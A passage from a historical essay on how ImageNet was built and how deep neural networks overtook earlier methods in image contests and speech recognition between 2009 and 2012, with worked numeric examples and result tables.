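The team sent each category's synonyms to several image search engines. Each engine returned at most about a thousand images per query, so the team also searched with broader terms added, such as "whippet dog" as well as "whippet," and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This gave more than 10,000 candidates per category on average. About one search result in ten matched the category, so 10,000 candidates would yield roughly 1,000 good images, the upper end of what the team wanted.

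People then checked the candidates through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where anyone can post small tasks and pay strangers to do them. Workers saw a definition of the category and a set of images, and marked the images that fit. Several workers judged each image, because people make mistakes and some categories are hard. For every category, at least ten people first voted on a sample of images. From these votes the team calculated how far to trust a given result:

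| Votes on an image | Chance that it shows a cat | Chance that it shows a Burmese cat |
|---|---|---|
| One yes | 85% | 69% |
| Two yes | 97% | 83% |
| Three yes | 99% | 90% |
| Two yes, one no | 85% | 68% |

Workers kept voting on each remaining image until the chance that it belonged in its category reached a set threshold. At a 95% threshold, two yes votes would be enough for a cat, but three would not be enough for a Burmese cat. Independent checkers found that 99.7% of the images in a sample of categories were correct. Russakovsky and colleagues later checked 1,500 of the contest's test images by hand and found five errors, so 99.7% of those were also correct.

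Li had first planned to hire Princeton undergraduates for the labeling, but she and her graduate student Jia Deng calculated that the job would take more than 18 years. With Mechanical Turk, it took about two, from 2008 to 2010, and involved some 49,000 workers in 167 countries.

Many of Li's colleagues thought the project was a mistake. A few months into it, a mentor told her, "I think you've taken this idea way too far," and advised her to grow with her field. In an interview that Dotan and Milli quote, Deng recalled skeptics asking why anyone would try to recognize thousands of objects when programs could not recognize even one well. The work strained Li's research budget, and when she moved to Stanford in 2009, she took the project and several of her students with her. That year's main American vision conference accepted the ImageNet paper as a poster rather than a talk.

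The skeptics' doubts were reasonable given the methods of the time, which struggled to use so many images. In the first ImageNet contest, each category had at least 668 training images, but a team from the University of California, Irvine, used only the first 400 in each. One of MIT's entries used 600,000 of the 1.26 million training images.

### The contests of 2010 and 2011

Li started the contest to draw attention to the collection. Teams trained their programs on about 1.2 million of its photographs, and each program could make five guesses for each new photograph. This was partly for fairness, because each photograph had only one official label, and a program that correctly named another object in the picture would otherwise lose the point.

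The organizers wanted as many teams as possible to enter. In their notice, *Announcing the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC2010)*, they promised a simple recognition program and precomputed features for every image. Most vision researchers already used features of this kind, so providing them saved work for teams with conventional methods but didn't help anyone training a convolutional network on pixels.

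*Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge 2010* (Berg, Li and Deng, 2010), presented at the workshop, reported that more than 150 people or groups registered that year and 11 teams submitted 35 entries. The organizers' own program had a top-5 error of 80%. The winning team, from NEC's American laboratory, the University of Illinois and Rutgers, had 28.2%. A team from the Xerox research center in France came second with 33.6%, and the University of Tokyo came third with 44.6%. The winning program's first guess was still wrong on 47% of the photographs.

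The leading entries of both years worked in three steps.

To compute local features, the program cuts the photograph into many small, overlapping patches and describes each with a fixed formula that a researcher designed. The most common formula, SIFT, divides the patch into a 4 × 4 grid. In each cell, it measures how strongly the brightness changes in each of eight directions, which gives 128 numbers per patch. These numbers change little when the lighting changes.

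Encoding turns a photograph's patches, which may number in the thousands, into a single fixed-length list of numbers. The simplest way is to find typical patterns among the patches of many photographs, then count how often each pattern occurs in a new photograph. A Fisher vector, which the Xerox team used, also records how the patches differ from the typical patterns.

Suppose one number describes each patch and the typical patterns are 2 and 8. One photograph has patches of 2.5, 3.5, 7 and 8, and another has 0.5, 1.5, 8 and 9. Both have two patches near each pattern, so their counts are the same. But the first photograph's patches average 1 above the first pattern and 0.5 below the second, while the other's average 1 below and 0.5 above. A real Fisher vector includes these average differences and also how widely the patches spread around each pattern. With 64 numbers per patch and 256 patterns,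 it has 64 × 256 × 2 = 32,768 numbers.

For each category, a linear classifier called a support vector machine learns one weight for every number in the list. To score a new photograph, the program multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the products. It does this for all 1,000 categories and names the five with the highest scores.

In the other entries, only the last step learned from the labels. If the SIFT formula or the encoding had discarded the detail that separates a weasel from a mink, more labeled photographs could not restore it. A convolutional network also learns its filters from the labels, so more labels can improve its features as well as its final decision. This is one reason to expect a million labels to help a network more than they helped the other entries.

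Researchers could still improve the pipeline by adding to it. In ImageNet's published results, NEC's entry with a single encoding had an error of 34.6%, slightly worse than Xerox's. Averaging in a second encoding lowered the error to 28.8%, and tuning for the top-5 score lowered it to 28.2%. But long encodings needed a lot of memory. At four bytes per number, the Fisher vectors in the example above would fill about 165 gigabytes for the 2010 training set. The Xerox team's winning 2011 entry compressed its vectors by cutting each one into short pieces and replacing every piece with the index of its nearest match in a small stored table.

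Xerox's winning error in 2011 was 25.8%. Only four teams entered, and Li wondered whether ImageNet was too much for most algorithms. The winning error had fallen by just 2.4 points. But the teams that returned had improved much faster:

| Team | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Xerox | 33.6% | 25.8% |
| University of Tokyo | 44.6% | 36.0% |
| National Institute of Informatics, Tokyo | 74.2% | 50.5% |

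NEC, the 2010 winner, did not return in 2011, so the two winning scores came from different teams. The organizers had also replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories, which makes the error trend an even weaker basis for calling AlexNet premature. The fast improvement probably came from teams catching up with the best existing methods, since the best 2012 entry without a neural network had an error of 26.2%, on a set with 90 new dog-breed categories.

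No team entered a deep network in 2010 or 2011. A group from Harbin used a neural network in 2010, but only to shorten lists of hand-designed features, and its error of 98.8% was barely better than guessing. Some participants had the background or the equipment to try one. MIT's 2010 team included Ruslan Salakhutdinov, who had recently finished his doctorate under Hinton, but its best entry combined several sets of features with a linear classifier. In 2011 the University of Amsterdam trained a support vector machine on a graphics card and used it to win a separate contest for locating objects.

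### Would someone else have built it?

If AlexNet depended on ImageNet, and ImageNet depended on Li, then the 2012 result depended on her as much as on the Toronto team. Her persistence clearly mattered to ImageNet. She worked on it for more than two years against advice, with money running short, and no other group had published a clean, labeled collection of similar size by 2012.

Other groups had already taken most of the steps that ImageNet combined. "80 Million Tiny Images" had used WordNet's nouns as search-engine queries, and vision researchers had used Mechanical Turk to label pictures before the ImageNet paper appeared. The photo-sharing site Flickr held more than three billion photographs by 2009. Benchmarks were also growing, with Caltech-256 following Caltech-101 in 2007.

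Mechanical Turk may have mattered less to AlexNet than the 18-year estimate suggests. The 2012 contest used about 1.43 million images, a tenth of the 14.2 million that ImageNet eventually held. If the estimate covered the whole collection, and labeling time rises in proportion to the number of images, students could have labeled the contest images in about two years. Krizhevsky and his colleagues at Toronto had paid students to label CIFAR-10, a much smaller dataset. A large university group could therefore have produced a training set like AlexNet's without Mechanical Turk.

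Companies were another possible source of labeled images. In the ESP game, two players typed words for the same picture and scored when they agreed, which produced labels for millions of images. Google licensed the game in 2006. Only about 60,000 of the labeled images were public, and players tended to type general words such as "bird" instead of "sparrow." A company could have trained a network on its own labels, but outsiders could not have checked the result or compared their methods with it. The company might therefore have reached high accuracy at about the same time without persuading vision researchers.

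Without Li, a public collection of about a million images would probably have appeared a few years later. This is a guess, because the large collections that followed, such as Microsoft's COCO in 2014, came after AlexNet had shown the value of such data. Building ImageNet took about two years, so most of the delay would have come from waiting for somebody to think such a collection was worth building.

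### Do advances follow datasets?

In 2016 the physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross argued that the pace of AI progress depends more on datasets than on algorithms. He compared the ages of the main dataset and the main algorithm behind each of six well-known advances.

| Advance | Age of dataset, years | Age of algorithm, years |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition of spontaneous speech, 1994 | 3 | 10 |
| Deep Blue's chess victory over Garry Kasparov, 1997 | 6 | 14 |
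| Google's translation from Arabic and Chinese, 2005 | 0 | 17 |
| IBM Watson's win on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | 1 | 20 |
| GoogLeNet, Google's winning ImageNet entry, 2014 | 4 | 25 |
| DeepMind's Atari-playing program, 2015 | 2 | 23 |
| Average | 2.7 | 18.2 |

AlexNet is not on the list, but it fits the pattern. By this measure, the 2012 result was on time, since it came three years after ImageNet's release in 2009 and 23 years after LeCun's first convolutional network trained with backpropagation.

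The measure is too loose to support a stronger conclusion. The datasets' ages range from zero to six years, so a win in 2010 or 2015 would also have fit. Wissner-Gross also chose his cases from successes, which excludes datasets like Tiny Images, which appeared in 2008 and led to no comparable advance within three years. His first case is doubtful too, because he credits the 1994 speech system with human-level performance, which most researchers would date more than twenty years later.

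The result also depends on which dates are used. An old algorithm usually needs many later changes before it succeeds, so counting from the first version makes it look ready earlier than it was. Datasets can have the opposite problem and look newer than they should. Google gathered its translation data in the same year as the advance, but that gap of zero may only mean that the team collected the data it needed once it had a system that could use it.

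This comparison leaves out computing power. Several groups reported large speed-ups from cheap graphics cards in the same year that ImageNet appeared. AlexNet came three years after both, so its date alone cannot show whether the data or the hardware mattered more.

Even if advances follow datasets by about three years, ImageNet may have been late. A group that started when Mechanical Turk opened in 2005 could have finished a collection the size of the contest's by about 2007. But graphics cards were slower then, and few people knew how to program them for neural networks, so an earlier ImageNet might only have meant a longer gap before someone trained a deep network on it.

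## Neural networks take over speech recognition, 2009–2012

Speech researchers had large labeled collections long before vision researchers did. The second release of Switchboard, a public set of recorded telephone calls with transcripts, dates from 1997, ten years before Fei-Fei Li decided to build ImageNet. In 2011 a team at Microsoft trained a deep neural network on about 300 hours of these calls. The network made about a third fewer errors than a strong conventional recognizer. Google and IBM also had deep networks that beat their own conventional recognizers before AlexNet won in the autumn of 2012.

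### How the older recognizers worked

A speech recognizer of the 2000s cut a recording into short slices called frames, usually a hundred per second, and computed about 39 numbers for each. The numbers described how much energy the sound had at low and high frequencies and how that energy was changing. Researchers had designed the formula for these numbers by hand, as they had for the SIFT features in computer vision.

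A hidden Markov model handled the order and length of the sounds. It splits each speech sound, or phone, into a few states, usually three for its beginning, middle and end. At every frame, the speaker either stays in the same state or moves on to the next, and the model has a probability for each. A slow speaker stays in each state for more frames, so one model of a word fits both slow and fast speech. The states are "hidden" because the recognizer has to infer them from the recorded sound.

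A phone sounds different depending on the phones next to it. English speakers form the "k" in "key" further forward in the mouth than the "k" in "cool." Recognizers therefore modeled triphones, which are phones with a particular phone on each side. With 40 phones, there are 64,000 possible triphones and, at three states each, 192,000 states. Most are too rare to learn from, so engineers let similar triphones share states. *Context-Dependent Pre-Trained Deep Neural Networks for Large-Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (Dahl, Yu and colleagues, 2011) describes a recognizer for Microsoft's Bing voice search that distinguished 53,000 triphones but had only 761 states.

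Gaussian mixtures scored each frame by how probable it would be if the speaker were in a given state. Each state had its own mixture, a set of bell curves describing the frames typical of it. Suppose one number describes each frame, and a state's mixture has two narrow bell curves, centered at 2 and 6. Frames of 2.1 and 5.8 score high, and a frame of 4 scores low. The Bing recognizer used 39 numbers to describe each frame and 24 bell curves for each state.

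The recognizer chose a transcript by combining the frame scores with the probabilities of moving between states and the estimates of a language model, which gives the likelihood that people would say a given series of words. If a recording matched "oak ridge church" and "oak bridge church" equally well, the recognizer could use the language model to choose between them.

Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, explain why Gaussian mixtures were a weak point. A mixture treats each frame as coming from just one bell curve, so it can't efficiently represent two things happening at once, such as a vowel and background music. The usual mixtures also needed the numbers describing a frame to be roughly unrelated. This made it hard to score several frames together, because neighboring frames are closely related.

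### What the network replaced

The new recognizers kept the hidden Markov model and the language model and replaced only the Gaussian mixtures. Instead, a single neural network scored all the states at once. Its input was usually the current frame and the five frames on each side. It had one output for each state, so the Bing network had 761 outputs.

A small conversion let the old system use the network's outputs. The hidden Markov model uses the probability of the sound given the state, but the network computes the probability of the state given the sound. Dividing each output by that state's frequency in the training data gives the probability the model uses, apart from a factor that is the same for every state and so does not affect the choice between them.

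If silence makes up 40% of the training frames and the middle of an "f" makes up 1%, the network might give a faint hiss a 50% probability of being silence and a 20% probability of being the "f." Dividing each probability by its category's share of the training frames gives 1.25 for silence and 20 for the "f," so the hiss is much better evidence for an "f." Dahl and colleagues found this division very important for recordings with long silences.

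To train the network, researchers needed the right state for every frame, but a person who transcribes a call writes down only the words. The old recognizer supplied the missing labels through a procedure called forced alignment. It already knew the words and therefore the order of the states, so it only had to find the most probable moments at which one state gave way to the next. For the word "so," with one state per sound and five frames, the scores might be:

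| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 | Frame 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for "s" | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Score for "o" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

If the change comes after frame 3, the product of the scores is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.27. If it comes one frame earlier, the product is 0.14, and one frame later it is 0.08. The recognizer therefore labels the first three frames "s" and the last two "o." (A real alignment also includes the probabilities of moving between states.)

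At a hundred frames per second, 24 hours of transcribed speech yield 8.6 million labeled examples, and 309 hours yield 111 million. These numbers overstate the amount of data, because neighboring frames sound similar and usually have the same label. But even a tenth of 111 million is about nine times the number of photographs in the ImageNet contest's training set.

The new method therefore depended on the old one for its training labels. Dahl and colleagues tried labels from several recognizers, and more accurate recognizers led to more accurate networks. Once they had a good network, they used it to align the recordings again and trained on the improved labels.

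### TIMIT and the 2009 workshop

Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton presented the first of these results in *Deep Belief Networks for phone recognition*, at a workshop on deep learning for speech recognition in December 2009. Hinton had organized the workshop with Li Deng and Dong Yu of Microsoft. The network had to identify the phones in TIMIT, a small collection of recorded sentences. The lecture slides *Neural Networks for Acoustic Modelling part 2* describe the usual setup, in which the network has 183 outputs, three for each of 61 phones, because each phone is divided into three states.

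The Toronto networks had up to eight hidden layers (those between the input and the output), each with a few thousand units. To train so many layers, Mohamed and colleagues used pretraining, which Hinton and others had introduced in 2006.

In pretraining, each layer learns to reconstruct its own input, without any labels. The program gives the layer a frame, and each unit switches on or off at random, with a probability that depends on its weighted sum. The program then runs the layer backward through the same weights, producing a rough copy of the frame, and computes the units' activity again from the copy. It adjusts each weight, which connects one input to one unit, by

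change = learning rate × (input × unit for the real frame − input × unit for the copy)

Suppose the input and the unit are both 1 for the real frame, but 0.6 and 0.5 for the copy. Their products are 1 and 0.3, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the weight grows by 0.1 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.07. The next time this unit switches on, it will make that input more active in the copy. After many frames, the program freezes the layer and trains another one on its outputs. When all the layers have starting weights, the program adds an output layer and trains the whole network on labels with backpropagation.

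*Deep learning of speech features for improved phonetic recognition* (Lee and Lee, 2011) reports that a deep belief network pretrained in this way had an error rate of 23.0% on TIMIT's main test, compared with 24.8% for the best earlier single system. Still, a speech researcher would have had good reasons to leave the workshop unconvinced. At about the same time, an IBM team achieved a similar improvement with conventional methods developed for larger tasks. TIMIT's main test also has only 192 sentences, and Hinton and colleagues warn that improvements on TIMIT often fail to carry over to harder speech.

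Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury (2013) recall in *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition* that Microsoft's researchers took the result further because the network's errors were very different from those of the best earlier system, which came from Li Deng's own work at Microsoft. The difference suggested that the network had strengths the older system lacked. The network also improved quickly. *Phone Recognition with the Mean-Covariance Restricted Boltzmann Machine* (Dahl, Ranzato and colleagues, 2010) reported an error of 20.5%, the lowest published for a system that did not adapt to individual speakers.

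### Bing voice search and Switchboard

The Bing experiment tested deep networks on the speech of real users. In 2008 Microsoft had recorded people asking their phones for businesses and places. The recordings included background noise, music, accents and hesitations. Dahl, a Toronto student interning at Microsoft, and his colleagues trained deep networks on 24 hours of these queries. The queries averaged about two words, and the researchers counted a query as correct only if every word was right. No system could have scored above 94%, because the other 6% of queries contained words outside the recognizer's vocabulary.

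The best network had five hidden layers of 2,048 units and got 69.6% of the test queries right, compared with 63.8% for the best Gaussian recognizer. Training took about four days on an Nvidia Tesla C1060, a graphics card built for computing, and would have taken about three months without it. An earlier Microsoft recognizer, trained on 130 hours of transcribed queries and about 2,000 hours that users had confirmed by clicking, had scored only 62.9%, although the two setups may have differed in other ways.

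Few outsiders could check a result on Microsoft's private recordings, but Switchboard was a public benchmark that many laboratories had used for years. For longer recordings like these, researchers report the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. If a caller says "call the oak ridge church" and the transcript reads "call oak bridge church please," one word is missing, one is wrong and one is added, so the word error rate is 3/5, or 60%.

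In *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, Seide, Li and Yu (2011) reduced the word error rate on one set of test calls from 27.4% to 18.5%. They used over 300 hours of training speech, more than 9,000 states and up to nine hidden layers. On four other sets of recordings that matched the training calls less well, the network made 22% to 28% fewer errors than the Gaussian recognizer. In the talk *Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, Seide (2013) said the reduction on Switchboard had reached over 40% and called it "arguably the largest gain" from any single technology in speech recognition.

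The 2011 network was about as accurate as Microsoft's best conventional system, which had an error rate of 18.6%. The conventional system had trained on 2,000 hours of calls, adapted to each speaker and gone through every recording several times. The network trained on 309 hours, did not adapt to speakers and needed only one pass, which in practice made several years of engineering unnecessary.

In a second paper that year, Seide, Li and colleagues, in *Feature Engineering in Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Conversational Speech Transcription*, broke the gain down into steps:

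| System | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures | 27.4% |
| Network with one hidden layer, scoring each frame alone | 29.4% |
| With five neighboring frames on each side | 25.7% |
| With about the same number of weights in seven hidden layers | 19.6% |
| After aligning the recordings again with the network | 18.6% |
| After setting about two thirds of the weights to zero | 18.5% |

Adding layers brought the largest improvement and hardly changed the number of weights. Widening a single layer helped much less. On another test set, increasing the only hidden layer from about 4,600 to 16,000 units reduced the error from 22.4% to 22.1%, while seven layers of 2,048 units reached 17.1%. The full training run took about 30 days on one or two Tesla GPUs.

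### Google, IBM and the joint paper

In 2012 Hinton and colleagues at Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM published a joint paper collecting their results on large-vocabulary speech recognition. The table shows word error rates, except for Bing, where the figure is the share of queries with at least one mistake.

| Task | Hours of training speech | Hidden layers | Gaussian mixtures | Deep network | Reduction in errors |
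|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing voice search | 24 | 5 | 36.2% | 30.4% | 16% |
| Switchboard | 309 | 7 | 27.4% | 18.5% | 32% |
| Broadcast news (IBM) | 50 | 6 | 18.8% | 17.5% | 7% |
| Google Voice Input | 5,870 | 4 | 16.0% | 12.3% | 23% |
| YouTube (Google) | 1,400 | 4 | 52.3% | 47.6% | 9% |

The gain was by far the largest on Switchboard, so "a third fewer errors" overstates how uniform the advance was. IBM's Gaussian recognizer and Google's for YouTube already used inputs adapted to each speaker, which left less for a network to improve. Seide and colleagues measured this effect on Switchboard and found that correcting for the length of a speaker's vocal tract made the Gaussian recognizer about 9% more accurate but the seven-layer network only 2%, because the network had largely learned to make the correction itself.

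Google's voice service transcribed search queries, messages and e-mails. Google trained the network to predict 7,969 states, using 5,870 hours of recordings (about 2.1 billion frames) labeled by its existing recognizer. Vanhoucke (2013), in *Acoustic Modeling and Deep Learning*, dates the start of Google's work to a summer 2011 internship by one of Hinton's students. By the time of the joint paper, Google had tested the network on recordings from the live service. Combining it with the old recognizer reduced the error further, to 11.8%.

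Hinton and colleagues discuss how to make a deep network fast enough for a public speech recognition service, though they do not report whether Google was already using its network to transcribe users' speech. At first, a deep recognizer needed 1.6 seconds to process one second of speech, so a user would have had to wait. Storing the weights as 8-bit numbers and using an ordinary processor's fastest instructions reduced this to 0.21 seconds, with no loss of accuracy. A graphics card needed 0.066 seconds.

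The joint paper came out in November 2012, but Deng and colleagues wrote in 2013 that the four groups had written it more than a year earlier, so the ImageNet result did not influence it. Yu, Seide and Li (2012) presented the Switchboard result at a main machine-learning conference in the summer of 2012, so machine-learning researchers outside speech could also have known about the work before the contest.

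### Pretraining turns out to be unnecessary

At first, deep networks seemed to depend on pretraining. Hinton and colleagues credit its successes with reviving interest in neural networks for speech. But training was so slow, even on graphics cards, that nobody could run enough experiments to find out which parts of the method mattered. Deng and colleagues describe the original method as a collection of intuitive guesses, each with little evidence behind it.

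Later comparisons showed that pretraining helped less when researchers had more labeled data and used more layers:

| Task | Hidden layers | Without pretraining | With pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIMIT, phone error rate | 6 | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Bing, queries with a mistake | 2 | 31.8% | 30.4% |
| Switchboard, gap in word error rate | 2 or 3 | Nearly 2 points higher | – |
| Switchboard, gap in word error rate | 7 | 0.3 points higher | – |

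On Switchboard, pretraining added only 0.3 points, a tiny part of the seven-layer network's total gain over the Gaussian recognizer, so the network would have won easily without it. Pretraining had also appealed to researchers because it could use unlabeled speech, but that mattered little too. When Microsoft's researchers added 24 hours of unlabeled Bing queries, accuracy rose from 69.6% to 69.8%. Adding the same recordings with labels raised it to 71.7%.

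By 2013 Deng and colleagues considered this kind of pretraining unnecessary when a very large amount of labeled data was available. The starting weights just had to be the right size. A unit in these networks converts the sum of its weighted inputs into an output between 0 and 1. Suppose it has 2,048 inputs, all close to 1, and each weight is randomly either +1 or −1. The sum will typically be about 45 or −45, so the output is stuck at almost exactly 1 or 0. Small changes to the weights then have no noticeable effect, so backpropagation can hardly improve them. With weights of +0.02 or −0.02, the sum is typically about 0.9 or −0.9, and the unit can learn. Pretraining happened to produce weights of a suitable size, but carefully choosing the size of the random weights had the same effect with far less work.

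### What changed since the hybrids of the 1990s

Hervé Bourlard, Nelson Morgan, Steve Renals and others had already combined neural networks with hidden Markov models in the late 1980s and early 1990s. They gave the network and the Markov model the same roles, and they also divided the network's output for each state by how common that state is. In the mid-1990s, many researchers thought the approach was promising for large vocabularies.

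The early networks usually had one hidden layer, and most of them predicted plain phones rather than triphones. Researchers did try to include the neighboring sounds, but they split the problem into two:

P(phone and context | sound) = P(phone | sound) × P(context | phone, sound)

If the first network gives "t" a probability of 0.6, and the second gives a preceding "s" a probability of 0.5 if the sound is a "t," the combined probability is 0.3. These hybrids slightly outperformed Gaussian mixtures on some tasks. Researchers rarely tried a single network with one output for every triphone state, because they assumed a network couldn't learn thousands of outputs. Seide and colleagues say this approach had long been considered ineffective until the Bing work showed otherwise.

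Meanwhile, Gaussian recognizers kept improving, and engineers could train them on many computers at once and adapt them easily to new speakers. Around 1999, many researchers started feeding a neural network's outputs into a Gaussian recognizer as extra inputs, which let them keep the tools they had already built. By 2010 several leading recognizers contained such a network, often trained on more than 1,000 hours of speech. So unlike most vision researchers, speech researchers had never stopped using neural networks, although they had given them a minor role.

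Predicting triphone states instead of plain phone states made the largest difference on Bing. In a network with one hidden layer, it raised the share of development queries recognized correctly from 59.3% to 68.1%, already above the Gaussian recognizer's 65.5%. Going from one hidden layer to five added only another 2.2 points. Triphone states helped partly because a finer label carries more information. Picking one of Switchboard's 9,304 states takes about 13 bits, compared with about 7.5 for one of TIMIT's 183.

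Graphics cards and more data made the large networks practical. The Switchboard recordings had been available since 1997, but training on them took 30 days in 2011, even with graphics cards. If the cards sped up training about 30-fold, as Dahl and colleagues found in their own setup, the same run would have taken about two and a half years on an ordinary processor of that time and would not have been feasible on one from 1997.

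### Was an idea missing?

Since pretraining proved unnecessary, faster chips were the main thing missing for the full Switchboard gain, which needed a deep network and a month on graphics cards. Cireşan and colleagues had also trained deep networks on handwritten digits without pretraining.

A smaller gain could have come much earlier. The Bing network with one hidden layer had about 2.4 million weights, compared with about 19 million for the five-layer one, so each pass through the data took about an eighth as much arithmetic. Dahl and colleagues estimated that fully training the five-layer network without a graphics card would take three months, which suggests less than two weeks for the small one. Even on a processor several times slower, training the small network would have taken a few weeks or perhaps two months, and it didn't need pretraining. Researchers could probably have run this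 experiment by the middle of the 2000s, but they had no reason to doubt that thousands of outputs were too many. By this estimate, a modest gain from neural networks in speech recognition was several years overdue, although an improvement of 2 or 3 percentage points might have impressed few people.

Pretraining may still have made the larger result happen sooner, because researchers who believed in it had a reason to expect that many layers would work this time. It did help on TIMIT, where the first experiments took place and labeled data was scarce. Without that belief, someone would still have had to decide to spend weeks of computing time on a kind of network that most of the field thought it had already tried.

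By the summer of 2012, deep networks had beaten speech recognizers that three of the largest technology companies had spent years tuning. Deep networks trained on graphics cards with a lot of labeled data had therefore worked well on commercially important problems before AlexNet. This supports the view that the ingredients of the ImageNet result were ready, but it is weaker evidence of how soon vision researchers would have changed their methods. Unlike AlexNet, the networks behind the joint paper's main results were not convolutional. Speech researchers had tried convolution earlier and abandoned it, probably because they applied it across time, which the hidden Markov model already handled well.

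Speech researchers could also try a deep network at little risk. They replaced one component of a working recognizer and measured the difference on a test they already trusted. A vision team that wanted to train a convolutional network on photographs had to replace its hand-designed features, encoding and classifier all at once.

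## Convolutional networks win image contests, 2011–2012

In January 2011, Schmidhuber's group at IDSIA, a research institute in Lugano, replaced the hand-designed features, encoding and classifier with a single convolutional network trained on graphics cards. The group won its four contests with networks of this kind, later called DanNet after the postdoctoral researcher Dan Cireşan.

### How DanNet worked

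Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011), in *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification*, describe DanNet, a network built much like LeNet, ending in fully connected layers, where every unit connects to every unit in the layer before. The main difference is that DanNet used max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each block of neighboring outputs, while LeNet averaged them. If an edge filter gives 0, 0, 0 and 8 in a block of four, averaging passes on 2 and max-pooling passes on 8. Max-pooling therefore keeps a strong response at full strength, wherever in the block it occurs. Behnke's group in Bonn had found in 2010 that max-pooling could speed up training and improve accuracy on new images.

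DanNet was also much wider than LeNet. For NORB, the collection of toy photographs that Scherer and Behnke had used, DanNet's two rounds of filtering produced 300 and 500 grids of outputs, compared with six and sixteen in LeNet-5.

Training started from small random weights and used plain backpropagation, with no pretraining. The program adjusted the weights after every image. Before each pass through the data, it could shift each photograph at random by up to 5%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of frogs, trucks and other things, this cut the error from 28.9% to 20.3%. The shifts helped because the network's last layers have separate weights for different positions, so they must learn that a frog on the left is the same thing as a frog on the right. Many researchers had assumed that a convolutional network would recognize a shifted object anyway, since it applies its filters at every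 position.

Backpropagation was the harder part to program for a graphics card. Each unit feeds many units in the next layer, so its error signal is the sum of many contributions. If the program processed the later units in parallel and sent each one's contributions back, several calculations would try to add to the same number at once, and the card would have to do those additions one at a time. DanNet's program instead runs a separate calculation for each earlier unit, finding the later units it fed and adding up their contributions, so no two calculations write to the same place.

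The card was 10 to 60 times as fast as an ordinary processor running a compiler-optimized program, with the largest gains on the largest networks. One pass through NORB took 35 minutes instead of more than 35 hours. Five passes were enough, so training took about three hours. Cireşan and colleagues found that their program ran two to three times as fast on a GTX 480 as on the older GTX 285, which Scherer and Behnke had used in 2009. Training on NORB would have taken six to nine hours on the older card, so the experiment did not need the newest hardware.

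### Narrow leads in 2011 and wider ones in 2012

A year later, *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) reported much better results on two of the three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Best by others, early 2011 | DanNet, January 2011 | Best by others, as given in February 2012 | Averaged networks, February 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.39% | 0.35% | 0.39% | 0.23% |
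| CIFAR-10 photographs | 20.40% | 19.51% | 18.50% | 11.21% |
| NORB toys | 2.87% | 2.53% | 5.00% | 2.70% |

DanNet's results in January 2011 would not have impressed a skeptic. On digits, it only matched the group's own 2010 network, which had no convolutional filters. On CIFAR-10, it led by less than one percentage point. The NORB figure is an average over 100 training runs, with errors from 1.72% to 3.69%, and it depended on a first layer of fixed, hand-designed filters that picked out contrast. Without that layer, the average error was 4.71%, well above the previous best, set by another neural network, from Bonn.

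The 2012 paper's claim of a 46% improvement on NORB is also doubtful. The paper compares its result with an error of 5.00% and leaves out the 2.87% that the group had cited a year earlier. Against 2.87%, the improvement would be 6%.

Much of the gain on the other two benchmarks came from averaging. The group trained several networks separately, gave them the same image and averaged the probabilities they assigned to each category. Suppose three networks are given a badly written 7 and assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to it being a 7, and the rest to it being a 1. The third network alone would classify it as a 1, but the average probability for a 7 is 0.67, so the combined answer is correct.

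Averaging helps only if the networks make different mistakes, so Cireşan and colleagues started each one from different random weights and trained some on altered versions of the images. For MNIST, they made six extra copies of the data, with the digits squeezed or stretched to widths from 10 to 20 pixels, and trained five networks on each of the seven versions. The 35 networks had an average error of 0.44% individually. Averaging their outputs reduced the error to 0.23%, close to the roughly 0.2% that people get wrong. A single network trained on all seven versions had an error of 0.52%, so the improvement came from averaging, not from the extra images. Each network took almost 14 hours to train, so training all 35 on one card would have taken about 20 days.

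After averaging, the 35 networks still misread 23 digits. These digits were hard for most of the networks, and many had broken strokes or wrong labels. If the networks' mistakes had been independent, averaging would have removed nearly all the errors.

On CIFAR-10, eight networks averaged 17.4% error individually and 11.2% when combined. The four that trained on unaltered colors averaged 15.9%, so even a single network beat the best rival. These networks had more layers of filters than the 2011 version, and the program now also rotated and rescaled the training photographs. The first clear win on photographs of everyday objects therefore dates from February 2012, only about half a year before AlexNet's.

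### Chinese characters and traffic signs

The first contest win was for recognizing handwritten Chinese characters, at the document-analysis conference ICDAR in 2011. Programs had to identify single characters from a set of 3,755. The training database had about 900,000 images, and the test set had 224,419 characters written by 60 people whose writing was not in the training database. The best result was 92.18% correct, an error rate of 7.82%, according to the abstract of *ICDAR 2011 Chinese handwriting recognition competition* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2011).

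IDSIA won despite a mistake that its researchers found only two years later. Cireşan and Schmidhuber (2013), in *Multi-Column Deep Neural Networks for Offline Handwritten Chinese Character Classification*, explain that their submitted program shrank the images with different software than they had used in training, which made the characters grainier than those the network had learned from. With matching software, the error would have been 5.78%. The same mistake lost them the 2013 contest, where they came second with an error of 5.58%, against the winner's 5.23%. On that contest's test set, their corrected networks had an error of 4.21%, compared with 3.87% for people.

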